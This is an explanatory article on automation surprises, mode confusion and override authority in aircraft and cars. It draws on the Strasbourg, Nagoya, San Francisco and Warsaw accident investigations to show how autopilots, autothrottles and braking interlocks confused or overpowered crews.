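# Automation surprises in aircraft and cars: unintended acceleration, antilock braking faults and flight-control software that pilots could not override

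## What automation surprise, mode confusion and override mean

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. The term comes from research on airline cockpits, where an autopilot may keep climbing when the crew expects it to level off. Drivers face the same problem in cars whose computers control the engine, the brakes and sometimes the steering. Most surprises only puzzle the pilot or driver, but some have ended in fatal crashes, followed by long disputes over whether the machine failed, the operator misunderstood it, or its designers gave the operator too little power to override it.

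### From the operator's hand to the machinery

In a simple light aircraft, a cable connects the pilot's control column to the surface it moves, and in an older car, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the engine. By-wire control replaces the cable with signals. A sensor measures how far the operator has moved the pedal, lever or stick. A computer uses that measurement and readings from other sensors to calculate a command, and an actuator, usually a hydraulic cylinder or an electric motor, moves the machinery. A fault or a false reading elsewhere in the system can therefore change what the machinery does even when the operator hasn't moved the control.

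Two surfaces on an aircraft's tail raise and lower the nose, a motion called pitch. The elevator is a hinged flap along the rear edge of the horizontal tail. When the pilot pulls back on the column, the elevator tilts up, the air pushes the tail down and the nose rises. The stabilizer is the larger surface in front of the elevator. On an airliner, a motor can tilt the whole stabilizer so the pilots don't have to keep pushing or pulling as speed and loading change. This movement, called stabilizer trim, is slow, but enough of it can overpower the elevator, and the pilot may then be unable to raise the nose even by pulling the column all the way back.

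The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle until a critical value. Beyond that, the airflow separates from the top of the wing and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose. Small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle, and computers use the readings to warn the crew or, in some designs, to move the controls. Envelope protection is flight-control software that keeps an aircraft within set limits of angle of attack, speed, bank and load. Pilots cannot exceed a hard limit with their normal controls, but they can exceed a soft limit by applying extra force. Engineers and pilots still dispute which is safer. Airbus aircraft have full protection in what the company calls normal law, and reduced protection in alternate law, which takes over after certain failures.

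An autopilot moves the same surfaces to hold a target set by the crew, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent. An autothrottle (Airbus calls its version autothrust) adjusts engine power, often to hold a speed. The two affect each other. If the autopilot puts the aircraft into a steep descent, the autothrottle can reduce power only to idle, after which the aircraft gains speed regardless of the target speed.

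Modern cars have electronic, or "by-wire", accelerators, but most still have hydraulic brakes. Sensors on the accelerator pedal send its position to a computer, which drives a small motor that opens the throttle, a valve that lets air into the engine. No cable joins the pedal to the throttle. The brake pedal pushes a piston, with help from a booster, and the piston forces fluid through pipes to the brakes at the wheels. This still works when the electronics are dead, although without the booster the driver has to push much harder. Computers can also change the brake pressure. Antilock brakes release pressure at a wheel that is about to lock, and automatic emergency braking raises the pressure even if the driver isn't pressing the pedal.

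### Modes, surprises and overrides

A mode is a state of a system that determines what it does with a given input. A car's gear selector sets its mode, so pressing the accelerator moves the car forwards in drive and backwards in reverse. Mode confusion means that the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. A driver who thinks the car is in drive when it is in reverse is confused about the mode before touching the pedal, but is surprised only when the car moves backwards.

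Mode confusion is a mistaken belief, while an automation surprise is an event, and either can occur without the other. A broken sensor can surprise a pilot who knows which mode the autopilot is in. Researchers have not always distinguished between the terms. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, list "lack of mode awareness", "mode confusion" and "automation surprise" as names that different authors gave to one class of problem, in which the crew expects one behaviour from the automation and gets another.

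An override is an operator action that makes the machine follow the operator instead of the automation, such as pressing a disconnect switch or braking while cruise control is holding a speed. Override authority is how far the operator's input prevails when it conflicts with the automation's. It may be complete, partial or absent, and in some machines it changes with the mode.

Most of this vocabulary comes from aviation psychology. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) applied the term "automation surprise" to cases where the crew is surprised by something the autoflight system does or does not do. They cited their 1997 work with Charles Billings for the term. Some later papers credit the idea to Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry, who wrote about flight-deck automation in 1980. In 1989 Wiener reported the questions pilots asked about their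 automation, and Woods and Sarter gave an extended version of his list. It includes "What is it doing now?", "How did I get into this mode?" and, on override, "How do I stop this machine from doing this?"

Woods and Sarter also described a surprise as beginning with a wrong input, or with a mode change that the system makes based on its own logic and sensor readings. The crew then expects the automation to do one thing when it will do another. Crews seldom notice this mismatch on their displays. They usually discover it when the aircraft flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then they may have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

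### Air Inter 148: one knob, two meanings

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter, flying from Lyon to Strasbourg, hit a wooded mountain in darkness and cloud. Nine of the 96 people on board survived. The French government Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) places the impact 10.5 nautical miles from the runway. The commission's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993) says the aircraft began its descent at the right distance but came down at 3,300 feet a minute instead of about 800.

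The crew set the autopilot's targets on a panel below the windscreen. A button in the middle switched between two pairs of modes, heading with vertical speed and track with flight path angle. The pilot used the same knob and display window to set a rate of descent in vertical-speed mode or an angle of descent in flight-path-angle mode. The window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "33", while a descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "3.3". The pilot could tell them apart by the decimal point and the mode letters, which were about a third of the size of the digits.

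The autopilot computer related angle and rate by simple trigonometry:

tan(descent angle) = vertical speed ÷ ground speed

At a ground speed of 145 knots, typical of an airliner's approach, an aircraft on a 3.3-degree path descends at about 850 feet a minute (14,700 feet a minute multiplied by 0.0577, the tangent of 3.3 degrees). With "33" in vertical-speed mode, the autopilot descends at 3,300 feet a minute, almost four times as fast. At 170 knots, the ground speed of the Air Inter aircraft as it started down, that rate produces a path of nearly 11 degrees.

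The flight recorders had not stored which pair of modes was active, so the investigators ran a numerical model of the aircraft in each mode and compared the results with the recorded flight. In flight-path-angle mode, even at the steepest angle the panel accepted, 9.9 degrees, the model reached only about 3,050 feet a minute, less than the recorded rate. The investigators also looked at the small jolt at the elevator that occurs when the autopilot eases its command near the target. They calculated that the jolt would occur at about 1,965 feet a minute in flight-path-angle mode and 2,250 in vertical-speed mode. The recording showed it at about 2,250. The commission concluded that the autopilot had almost certainly been in vertical-speed mode.

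It was much harder to establish what the captain believed. A few minutes before the descent, he had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees. He may then have dialled 3.3 believing that flight-path-angle mode was active, having forgotten the mode button or pressed an identical button next to the knob, which switched the altitude reading between feet and metres. Or he may have known that he was in vertical-speed mode and set the briefed number without thinking about its units. In *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), the Commission of Investigation called these two human errors "quite probable" and a fault in the panel "very improbable", but said it could not establish the reason for the descent rate with any degree of certainty. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), later wrote in *Airbus A320-111* that the inquiry had found the mode error "highly probable", which is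 firmer than the commission's own wording.

Strasbourg is a likely but unproven case of mode confusion in the strict sense, which requires that the captain thought he was in flight-path-angle mode. The design of the panel matters under both probable explanations, because "33" and "3.3" were easy to mistake for each other. The Commission of Investigation could not demonstrate that the layout had caused the accident, but it thought the layout made such errors more likely, particularly for a crew new to the aircraft. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. According to the FAA, two zeros were added to the display after the accident, so that the same selection reads "-3300".

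The impact came 58 seconds after the descent began. The vertical-speed pointer ran to the end of its scale, at 2,000 feet a minute, and turned amber. Both pilots were busy lining the aircraft up with the runway and omitted the prescribed checks of height against distance. Twenty-eight seconds before the impact, the captain noticed the speed rising and extended the airbrakes, apparently without looking for the cause. Air Inter had not fitted a ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted the pilots.

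The captain could have overridden the autopilot at any point in that minute. Seven weeks earlier, he had overridden it to level off another A320 that had started to descend at 5,000 feet a minute. At Strasbourg the autopilot remained engaged until the last second or so, and the recorded data show no movement of either pilot's stick. Being able to override the autopilot did not help because the crew had not noticed that anything was wrong. Accident statisticians class such crashes as "controlled flight into terrain". Woods and Sarter suggested that "managed flight into terrain" would describe some of them better, since the automation flies the aircraft while the crew supervises.

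### Malfunction, false data and misreading

Three different situations can lie behind an automation surprise, and the operator may be unable to tell them apart at the time.

- **The system malfunctions.** A broken component or a software error makes it depart from its design. The panel fault that the Strasbourg inquiry considered would have been of this kind. Eight months after the accident one Air Inter control panel passed corrupted values to the autopilot on three occasions, and investigators traced the trouble to a faulty memory chip.
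- **The system works as designed on false data.** Suppose that an angle-of-attack vane jams at a high reading. Software written to prevent a stall then lowers the nose of an aircraft that is flying normally, and every part of the chain after the vane does what its engineers specified.
- **The system works as designed and the operator misreads it.** On either of the commission's two probable explanations, the autopilot at Strasbourg carried out exactly the command it had received.

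Mauro and colleagues classify surprises differently, attributing them to undetected failures in sensors or other systems, interfaces that give too little information, and pilots' mistaken mental models. This groups bad sensors with bad computers and separates poor displays from poor understanding. False data is still worth treating separately, because a computer that relies on a single sensor can pass every test against its specification and still be dangerous. An investigator who checks only whether the computer worked will find nothing wrong with it.

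Showing that a system worked as designed does not settle who was at fault, because the design may have been poor. Woods and Sarter heard designers respond to evidence of trouble by saying the system had "performed as designed". They objected to the choice between human error and too much automation, and said the failure lay in the coordination between crew and machine. The disagreement has lasted, and *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) contrasts a model for judging the individual operator's thinking against a norm with one for studying how people and machines make sense of a situation together.

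In car cases, another possibility is pedal misapplication, in which the driver presses the accelerator while intending to press the brake. The car responds correctly to the pedal and its automation has not failed, but a driver who is certain of having braked will report that the car accelerated on its own.

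## Nagoya 1994 and San Francisco 2013: crews mistaken about the automation's mode

The Air Inter pilots at Strasbourg never tried to override their autopilot because they had not noticed anything wrong. Two years later, on the night of 26 April 1994, the pilots of a China Airlines Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, in Japan, noticed within seconds that the aircraft had entered a mode they did not want. The first officer pushed the control column forward for most of the next minute, and as he pushed, the autopilot trimmed the tail the other way, to raise the nose. The aircraft eventually pitched steeply upwards, stalled and crashed beside the runway, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

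In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall at San Francisco. Its autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed, and none of the pilots in the cockpit had noticed. Three passengers died.

### From the go lever to the stall at Nagoya

The first officer was flying the approach by hand, with both autopilots off, when he accidentally triggered the go lever at about 1,070 feet. Pilots use this lever to begin a go-around, in which they abandon the landing and climb away. It sits just below the knob of the thrust lever and moves in the same direction as the thrust lever does when a pilot reduces power, so the pilot can trip it by mistake, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission. The engines' thrust rose, and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer, switched to go-around mode.

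The captain saw the change and told the first officer to "disengage it", probably meaning the mode. The aircraft had levelled off at about 1,040 feet and was now above its descent path. Thirteen seconds after the first officer touched the lever, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots. Neither announced it, and the commission could not establish which of them had done it. The pilots may have wanted to select land mode and let the autopilots bring the aircraft back to the path. But the autopilots engaged in the flight director's current mode, which was go-around, and pressing the land button does not cancel that mode. The pilot first has to select another vertical mode and another lateral mode. The autopilots therefore began a climb while the first officer was pushing the nose down to land.

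The first officer's push moved the elevators. The autopilots could not move them back, but they still controlled the stabilizer, and over about 18 seconds the automatic trim moved it from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. Over the same period, his elevator input grew from 3.5 to 8.5 degrees nose-down. For a while the two movements roughly cancelled out. He also reduced thrust, and the aircraft came back down towards its path, so the approach seemed to be recovering. But the stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, and a degree of stabilizer movement has a much larger effect than a degree of elevator movement. The nose began to rise again although he was still pushing.

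The cockpit voice recorder picked up the sound of the electric trim switch three times. The first officer was probably trying to relieve the heavy force on the column, but the switch had no effect while the autopilots were engaged. He disconnected the autopilots at about 700 feet, but the stabilizer stayed where they had left it. Two seconds later he told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down."

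Another automatic system, alpha floor, then made things worse. It adds thrust when the A300's angle of attack becomes too high, to keep the aircraft from stalling. At about 570 feet, with the speed down to 127 knots, the angle passed the 11.5-degree threshold and the engines went to high power. The engines hang below the wings, so more thrust also pushes the nose up. A pilot can normally counter this with the elevator, but the first officer had already used much of its travel against the stabilizer. The commission described alpha floor as incompatible with the out-of-trim condition, because it raised the nose and left the crew less time and fewer ways to recover.

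Fifty-eight seconds after the first officer touched the go lever, the captain took control. He pushed the column fully forward and reduced thrust, but the aircraft started to climb. Eight seconds later he abandoned the landing and applied go-around thrust, with the nose already 21.5 degrees up. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, at which point the speed was 78 knots, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (1994). The captain used the trim switch only in short bursts, from which the commission inferred that he did not know the stabilizer's position. The aircraft stalled, reached about 1,730 feet and fell. It hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer touched the lever.

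### Why pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot

In most modes, a push or pull of more than 15 kilograms on the column disconnected the A300's autopilot. Airbus had made exceptions for go-around mode and for land mode in the last part of an approach. In those modes, a device called a torque limiter let a pilot who pushed hard enough overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators. The autopilot stayed engaged, however, and kept trimming the stabilizer to follow its own flight path. The stabilizer is larger than the elevators, and the pilot could not override the autopilot's control of it with the column.

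Airbus had provided this override to protect pilots from a malfunctioning autopilot. It would have worked well for a sudden fault lasting a second or two, since the trim moves slowly. But Airbus warned in the operating manual that a long push against a normally working autopilot could leave the aircraft dangerously out of trim. The commission found the manual hard to follow. Airbus had described the override as a protection and had also told pilots not to work against the autopilot, without giving them a way to judge whether the autopilot was malfunctioning. A pilot whose aircraft will not descend may well conclude that it is.

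The crew could have stopped the trimming by pressing the button on either control wheel to disconnect the autopilots. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, turning the trim wheel between the seats by hand would also have disconnected the pitch trim. But a pilot would have had no reason to do either without knowing that the stabilizer was moving. The trim wheels turned and two indicators showed the stabilizer's position, but both were on the centre pedestal, out of the pilots' line of sight in a dark cockpit.

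The A300 also had a warning sound, the whooler, for stabilizer movement. It originally sounded whether a pilot or the autopilot was trimming. During certification, the British authorities asked Airbus to reduce excessive use of the warning during automatic landings, but Airbus removed it whenever the autopilot was in command. The commission thought that a continuous whooler at Nagoya would have led the crew to suspect the automatic flight system and check it.

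The crew may not have been confused about which mode the aircraft was in. The captain read the mode display correctly and twice told the first officer that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The commission offered several explanations for why he still kept ordering the first officer to push. He may not have realised that the autopilots were on. He may have thought that the first officer had cancelled go-around mode when told to. Or he may have known the mode but wrongly believed that a pilot could safely overpower the autopilots in it, as he might have expected from his time on the Boeing 747. The A300's design encouraged that belief, because in some other phases of an approach pilots could help the autopilot with light pressure on the controls.

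### Earlier incidents and the modification that came too late

Before Nagoya, pilots had pushed against the autopilot of an A300 or the closely related A310 at least three times, and each time the aircraft had pitched up steeply. The commission's accounts of these incidents and of Nagoya show that the crews differed in how they understood the situation.

| Incident | Autopilot mode | What the crew believed | Highest pitch | Lowest speed |
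|---|---|---|---|---|
| A300-600, March 1985 | Altitude hold | The autopilot was off, when it was on | 24° | 119 knots |
| A300, Helsinki, January 1989 | Go-around, after the captain tripped the lever | The autopilot was still on, after it had disengaged | 35.5° | 94 knots |
| A310, Moscow, February 1991 | Go-around, on instructions from air traffic control | The autopilot was still on, after it had disengaged | 88° | 30 knots |
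| A300-600R, Nagoya, April 1994 | Go-around, after the first officer tripped the lever | Uncertain | 52.6° | Below 75 knots |

The pilots at Moscow had wanted to go around. They pushed forward on the controls only to soften a climb they found too steep, and the stabilizer moved to 12 degrees nose-up. The A310 stalled, dived and climbed again repeatedly, reaching 11,755 feet on its fourth climb. The crew regained control after reducing thrust and unintentionally operating the electric trim. At Helsinki the captain recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand. Both aircraft had more height in which to recover than the one at Nagoya. When the NTSB wrote to the FAA in August 1994, it had also heard of a similar event on an Eastern Airlines A300 at Atlanta in 1987 but had not confirmed it.

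Airbus responded to the 1985 incident by adding the 15-kilogram disconnect, which the French authorities approved in March 1988. The exceptions for land and go-around modes date from this change. The Nagoya aircraft was built with this disconnect. After Helsinki and Moscow, Airbus extended the disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet and offered the change to airlines in a service bulletin dated 24 June 1993. Airbus classed the bulletin as "recommended" rather than "mandatory" and, according to the FAA, cited operational benefits or passenger comfort as the reason for the change.

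China Airlines received the bulletin that July and judged it not to be urgent. Its own workshop could not modify the flight control computers, so it planned to have each one modified when it next went away for repair. None did in the ten months between the bulletin's date and the crash. The airline may not have expected a long wait, since it had sent eight of these computers for repair in 1992.

The commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the out-of-trim condition, and the figures in the manual support this. A pilot needed about 20 kilograms of forward force to overpower the autopilot's hold on the elevators. The first officer was overpowering it, so he was almost certainly pushing with more than the 15 kilograms that would have disconnected the modified autopilot. Because he was already pushing when the autopilots came on, the modification would probably have made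 them disconnect almost at once, leaving the stabilizer close to its original 5.3 degrees.

The NTSB reached a similar view by making a comparison with other manufacturers' airliners. It told the FAA that autopilots on Boeing and Douglas airliners had various ways of disconnecting or cutting out the trim when a pilot opposed them, at any altitude and in any mode, and that only the A300 and A310 seemed to lack a warning of stabilizer movement. It was also dissatisfied with the modification, because below 400 feet a pilot could still push against the autopilot without disconnecting it. The NTSB thought that left enough time for the stabilizer to reach its limit before landing.

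China Airlines had modified its aircraft by early September 1994. France had made the modification compulsory that August and given operators two years to complete it. In November, the FAA gave American operators 60 days. The FAA later rewrote its certification rules on how autopilots must respond when a pilot overrides them.

The FAA's account of the accident describes the Japanese inquiry as focusing "primarily on flight crew error", which fits poorly with the commission's list of twelve causal factors. Five concern only what the pilots did or failed to do, such as the captain's late decision to take over and the poor coordination between them. Another five concern the trim conflict, the missing warning, alpha floor and the handling of the modification. The remaining two are the accidental use of the go lever and the crew's poor understanding of the automation, and for each the commission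 named a design or a manual that had contributed to the pilots' mistake. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport* was closer to the findings in reporting that both companies had been blamed.

### San Francisco: an autothrottle in HOLD

The Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 was making a visual approach in the late morning. Of the 307 people aboard, three died and 49 were seriously injured, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

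In speed mode, the 777's autothrottle moves the thrust levers to hold the speed the pilots have selected. In flight level change mode, which pilots use to climb or descend to a new altitude, the autothrottle sets a suitable thrust and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. During a descent in this mode, the levers move back to idle and the autothrottle changes to HOLD, in which it stops moving them. This is safe while the autopilot is controlling the speed, but if the pilot disconnects the autopilot, no automatic system is controlling it.

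The Asiana aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. According to SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013 (LOC HF FIRE AW)*, he selected flight level change, but the altitude set on the control panel was above the aircraft, so the automation started to climb towards it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, and then lowered the nose. Neither he, the pilot monitoring him, nor the observer in the cockpit noticed the mode change, although a small display in front of the pilots showed it.

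The crew then came close to restoring automatic speed control by accident. The NTSB found that the 777's autothrottle returns to speed mode when the autopilot and both flight directors are off. Asiana pilots had an informal practice, not taken from Boeing's manuals, of turning both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. They did this on circling approaches but not on visual ones. On this approach the pilot flying called for the flight director to be off, but the two were never off at the same moment. If they had been, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling the speed. Boeing's manuals did not explain that the crew's protection against flying too slowly depended on the order in which they operated the two switches.

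The aircraft passed down through the normal 3-degree path at about 500 feet, descending at 1,200 feet a minute with the engines still at idle. The crew's target speed was 137 knots, at which a 3-degree path requires a descent of only about 730 feet a minute in still air. Asiana's procedures required a stable approach by this height, and this one was not stable, but the crew continued. As the aircraft sank below the path, the pilot flying pulled the nose up to stretch the descent. Without more thrust, this cost him speed. At 90 feet, when the monitoring pilot called out "speed", the aircraft was doing 110 knots. Lift varies with the square of speed:

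(110 ÷ 137)² ≈ 0.64

At the same angle of attack, the wings were therefore producing less than two-thirds as much lift as at the target speed. The pilot could make up the difference only by increasing the angle of attack, which adds drag and brings the wing closer to a stall.

According to *Asiana 214*, in the trade publication AIN, the low-speed alert came about 11 seconds before impact. The instructor in the right-hand seat advanced the throttles seven seconds before impact, just as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated. Jet engines take several seconds to build thrust from idle, so the aircraft could not climb away in time.

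The NTSB assigned the probable cause entirely to the crew, citing their mismanagement of the descent, the flying pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of the airspeed and a late go-around. It listed as contributing factors the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems and the inadequate explanations of them in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, which had made a mode error more likely. Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) reported.

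There is a good case for this division. Watching the airspeed is among the most basic duties on an approach, the airspeed indicators were working, and any of the pilots could have called for a go-around much earlier. But the "unintended deactivation" was partly a result of the design. The pilot pulled the thrust levers back because he was too high, and it was reasonable to want less thrust. Boeing's engineers had designed the system so that doing this in that mode also switched off the speed control until someone reset it. The pilot needed to know this, and Boeing had not explained it well.

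### How the two cases differ

At Nagoya the pilots could feel that something was wrong but had trouble finding the cause. The column was unusually heavy, they could not get the nose down, and the captain asked aloud what was the matter with the aircraft. At San Francisco the controls gave no resistance and the levers stayed where the pilot had put them, so only the mode display and the falling airspeed could alert him. Researchers studying mode awareness have since run experiments on whether pilots notice such displays.

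The remedies differ as well. The A300 needed an autopilot that gave way when the pilot pushed against it. The 777's autothrottle already gave way by no longer moving the levers once the pilot took hold of them, but it didn't resume when the speed became dangerously low.

An autothrottle that stays engaged while the pilot is trying to override it can also be dangerous. Seven months before Nagoya, the automation of an Air France Boeing 747 began an unwanted go-around on approach to Tahiti. The pilot held the thrust levers back by hand and continued the landing. According to the FAA, one lever slipped from his grip during the landing and the automation moved it to full forward thrust. With the other engines in reverse, the aircraft swerved off the runway and into a lagoon. Everyone on board survived.

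## Warsaw 1993: landing logic that held back the brakes

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its pilots were flying by hand and controlling the thrust themselves, unlike the crews at Nagoya and San Francisco, who got into trouble with an autopilot and an autothrottle. The Lufthansa pilots touched down and tried to brake, but for nine seconds the aircraft's computers kept the ground spoilers and thrust reversers shut. The A320 ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an earth embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died: the training captain in the right-hand seat, and a passenger in the smoke-filled cabin.

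### The conditions for each device

An airliner has three ways of slowing down after landing. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise and destroy much of its lift, putting the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn part of the engines' exhaust forwards. The wheel brakes depend on the tyres' grip, and therefore on the spoilers too.

The A320 has a main landing-gear leg under each wing, and each leg contains a strut, a shock absorber that shortens under load. The computers used the struts and the speed of the wheels to establish whether the aircraft was on the ground. Poland's Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), gives these conditions:

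| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Selected AND (both main struts compressed OR wheel speed above 72 knots on both main legs) |
| Thrust reversers | Selected AND both main struts compressed |
| Wheel brakes, normal mode | Wheel speed above 0.8 × V₀ on both main legs |

Compressing one strut took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. V₀ is a reference speed that the braking computer calculates. According to Leyman's *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996), it normally corresponds to the aircraft's ground speed, with special treatment while the wheels are spinning up. Antilock brakes in cars also compare wheel speed with vehicle speed. The pilots could bypass the wheel-speed condition by switching off the anti-skid system, at the risk of locking the wheels, but they had no equivalent switch for the spoilers or the reversers.

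The published accounts of this logic disagree. The conditions in the table come from the commission's technical description of the aircraft, the most specific account. Elsewhere in its report, the commission wrote that the wheel brakes needed a wheel speed of 72 knots, and that strut compression had armed all three devices. Leyman wrote that one main wheel on the ground, turning at 72 knots, was enough to release both the spoilers and the reversers. Ladkin found the pilots' manual's description of the braking systems ambiguous and incomplete when he translated it into formal logic in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*.

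### From the first contact to the embankment

Two aircraft landing ahead of the Lufthansa flight had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can reduce an aircraft's airspeed close to the ground. The crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed as a reserve. The wind then shifted, the airspeed rose further and nobody reduced the thrust. The aircraft passed 50 feet at 159 knots, 29 knots above the reference speed for its weight. A tailwind raised its speed over the ground to 172 knots. The pilot flying did not bring the thrust levers back to idle until the aircraft was 6 feet up, and it floated a long way before touching down.

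He was also holding the right wing low to counter a crosswind from the right, so the right main wheels touched first. The distances below are measured from the start of the 2,800-metre runway.

| Seconds after first contact | Event | Distance | Ground speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right main strut compresses | 770 m | 170 knots |
| 3 | Nose wheel touches down | 1,028 m | 164 knots |
| 4 | Crew set the reverser levers to full | 1,113 m | 164 knots |
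| 9 | Left main strut compresses | 1,525 m | 154 knots |
| 11 | Spoilers fully open | 1,680 m | 148 knots |
| 12 | Reversers start to move | 1,756 m | 144 knots |
| About 13 | Wheel brakes begin to work | About 1,830 m | 136 knots |
| 14 | Reversers reach full thrust | 1,900 m | 132 knots |
| 31 | End of the runway | 2,800 m | 72 knots |
| 34 | Embankment | 2,890 m | 58 knots |

The recorded speeds give an estimate of the runway used before both struts had compressed. The average of 170 and 154 knots is 162 knots, or about 83.3 metres a second:

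83.3 m/s × 9 s ≈ 750 m

According to the commission's distances, the aircraft travelled 755 metres, more than a quarter of the runway, between first contact and the touchdown of its left landing gear. It had travelled about 1,060 metres by the time the wheel brakes began to work. It lost only 16 knots in the first nine seconds and 40 in the next nine. The pilot had pressed the brakes immediately after first contact and, when nothing happened, had asked the other pilot to help.

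The left strut took so long to compress because the wings were still carrying most of the aircraft's weight. A low-winged airliner with full flap produces a lot of lift close to the ground, even when all its wheels are on the runway. Leyman, who had worked on the A320's landing gear, estimated the lift at 51.5 tonnes at an airspeed of 152 knots, about the speed at first contact. The aircraft weighed just under 59 tonnes, so the wheels were carrying only 7.3 tonnes. That was enough to compress one strut, but compressing both took 12.6 tonnes. The spoilers would have removed much of the lift, but they couldn't open until the lift had fallen without them.

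Estimates differ on how much the crosswind technique contributed to the delay. Leyman calculated that even a landing with the wings level would have delayed braking by about four seconds, until the airspeed fell to 143 knots. On that estimate, the bank accounts for roughly five of the nine seconds. The commission, citing an analysis by the French manufacturer Aérospatiale, thought that the struts could not both have compressed until the airspeed fell to about 136 knots, which is when they did. If so, the bank made little difference to the delay. But it did mislead the crew, because the right leg hit the runway firmly enough to make them think both legs were down.

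Wheel speed could also satisfy the spoiler logic, but the runway was too wet for this to work. A tyre that hits standing water at high speed can aquaplane, meaning that it rides up on the water and loses its grip, and the wheel then spins up slowly or not at all. Parts of the runway were under several millimetres of water, three of the four main tyres had worn treads, and there was little weight on any of them. Leyman estimated the friction at about 0.1 throughout the landing roll, far below that of an ordinary wet runway, and thought the commission had underrated aquaplaning as a cause. He concluded that the delay would not have occurred without aquaplaning. This follows from his version of the rule, in which one spinning wheel was enough. Under the commission's version, the wheels on the left leg also had to reach 72 knots, and they were carrying very little weight, if they were touching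 the runway at all.

No component had failed, and the strut readings were correct. Airbus's engineers had used strut compression and wheel speed as evidence of landing, but an aircraft could be moving along a flooded runway at 150 knots without producing either.

### Why the interlock existed

An interlock blocks an action until a set condition is met. Ground spoilers need one because opening them in the air takes away the lift holding the aircraft up. A thrust reverser that opens in flight can be worse. On 26 May 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 was climbing from Bangkok towards Vienna when the reverser on its left engine deployed without a command. The aircraft stalled and broke up, killing all 223 people on board.

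The Warsaw A320 was built in 1990, before the Lauda Air accident, so that accident cannot have prompted its logic, but it shows the kind of disaster the designers were trying to prevent. The Lauda Air pilots also had not selected reverse. A ground check on the pilot's lever guards against selecting reverse too early, but other safeguards have to deal with a reverser that opens by itself. Airbus (2005) described an event in which an A320's reverser deployed at about 6,500 feet and the engine's control system cut its thrust to idle within ten seconds. Both of the actuators that should have locked the reverser shut had been left wired in the unlocked position.

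Designers choosing the condition for an interlock have to weigh the risk of releasing the devices too early against the risk of releasing them too late. If one briefly loaded wheel is enough, the spoilers may open while the aircraft is bouncing back into the air, but if both legs must be firmly loaded, the devices will sometimes open late. Most landings leave enough runway for a short delay, whereas a reverser opening in flight may be unrecoverable, so Airbus had good reason to choose the stricter condition for the reversers.

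An interlock can also keep a reverser open when the crew need it closed. SKYbrary's *A320, Copenhagen Denmark, 2022* describes an A320 that bounced several times on landing before its reversers deployed. The captain decided to go around, but the left main leg was off the ground when he set the thrust. The engine software would not stow a reverser without weight on the wheels, so the left one stayed open. The crew briefly lost full control and narrowly avoided leaving the runway, then flew a circuit on one engine and landed. In its account of a go-around in which one reverser stayed deployed, Airbus stressed that following its procedures would prevent a repeat, but it also developed changes to the aircraft as further safeguards.

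### How the inquiry weighed the crew, the wind and the design

The commission attributed the accident to the crew's "incorrect decisions and actions". It added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the braking systems, and that the operating manual contained too little information about the extra landing distance they would need.

The commission made substantial findings against the crew. The A320's tailwind limit for landing was 10 knots, and the recorded tailwind at touchdown was 18. The cockpit displays showed the wind and the difference between airspeed and ground speed, and the pilots discussed the change in the wind but did not act on it. They had switched off the weather radar once they could see the airport. They touched down far along the runway and continued the landing, although the commission thought a go-around was justified and still possible. They would have had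 to decide quickly, because they selected reverse four seconds after first contact and A320 crews must not abandon a landing once the reversers have deployed. The flight was a check for the pilot flying, who had not flown in the previous 90 days, and the commission thought the training captain had given him too much independence.

The tower had given the pilots poor information. When it cleared them to land, it reported a wind from 160 degrees at 25 kilometres an hour, which on that runway is a headwind of roughly 10 knots. The controllers had no certified current readings of the surface wind, and the weather service's data reached them late. The airport's recorded weather broadcast used averaged winds and forecast no significant change, although a cold front was about to arrive.

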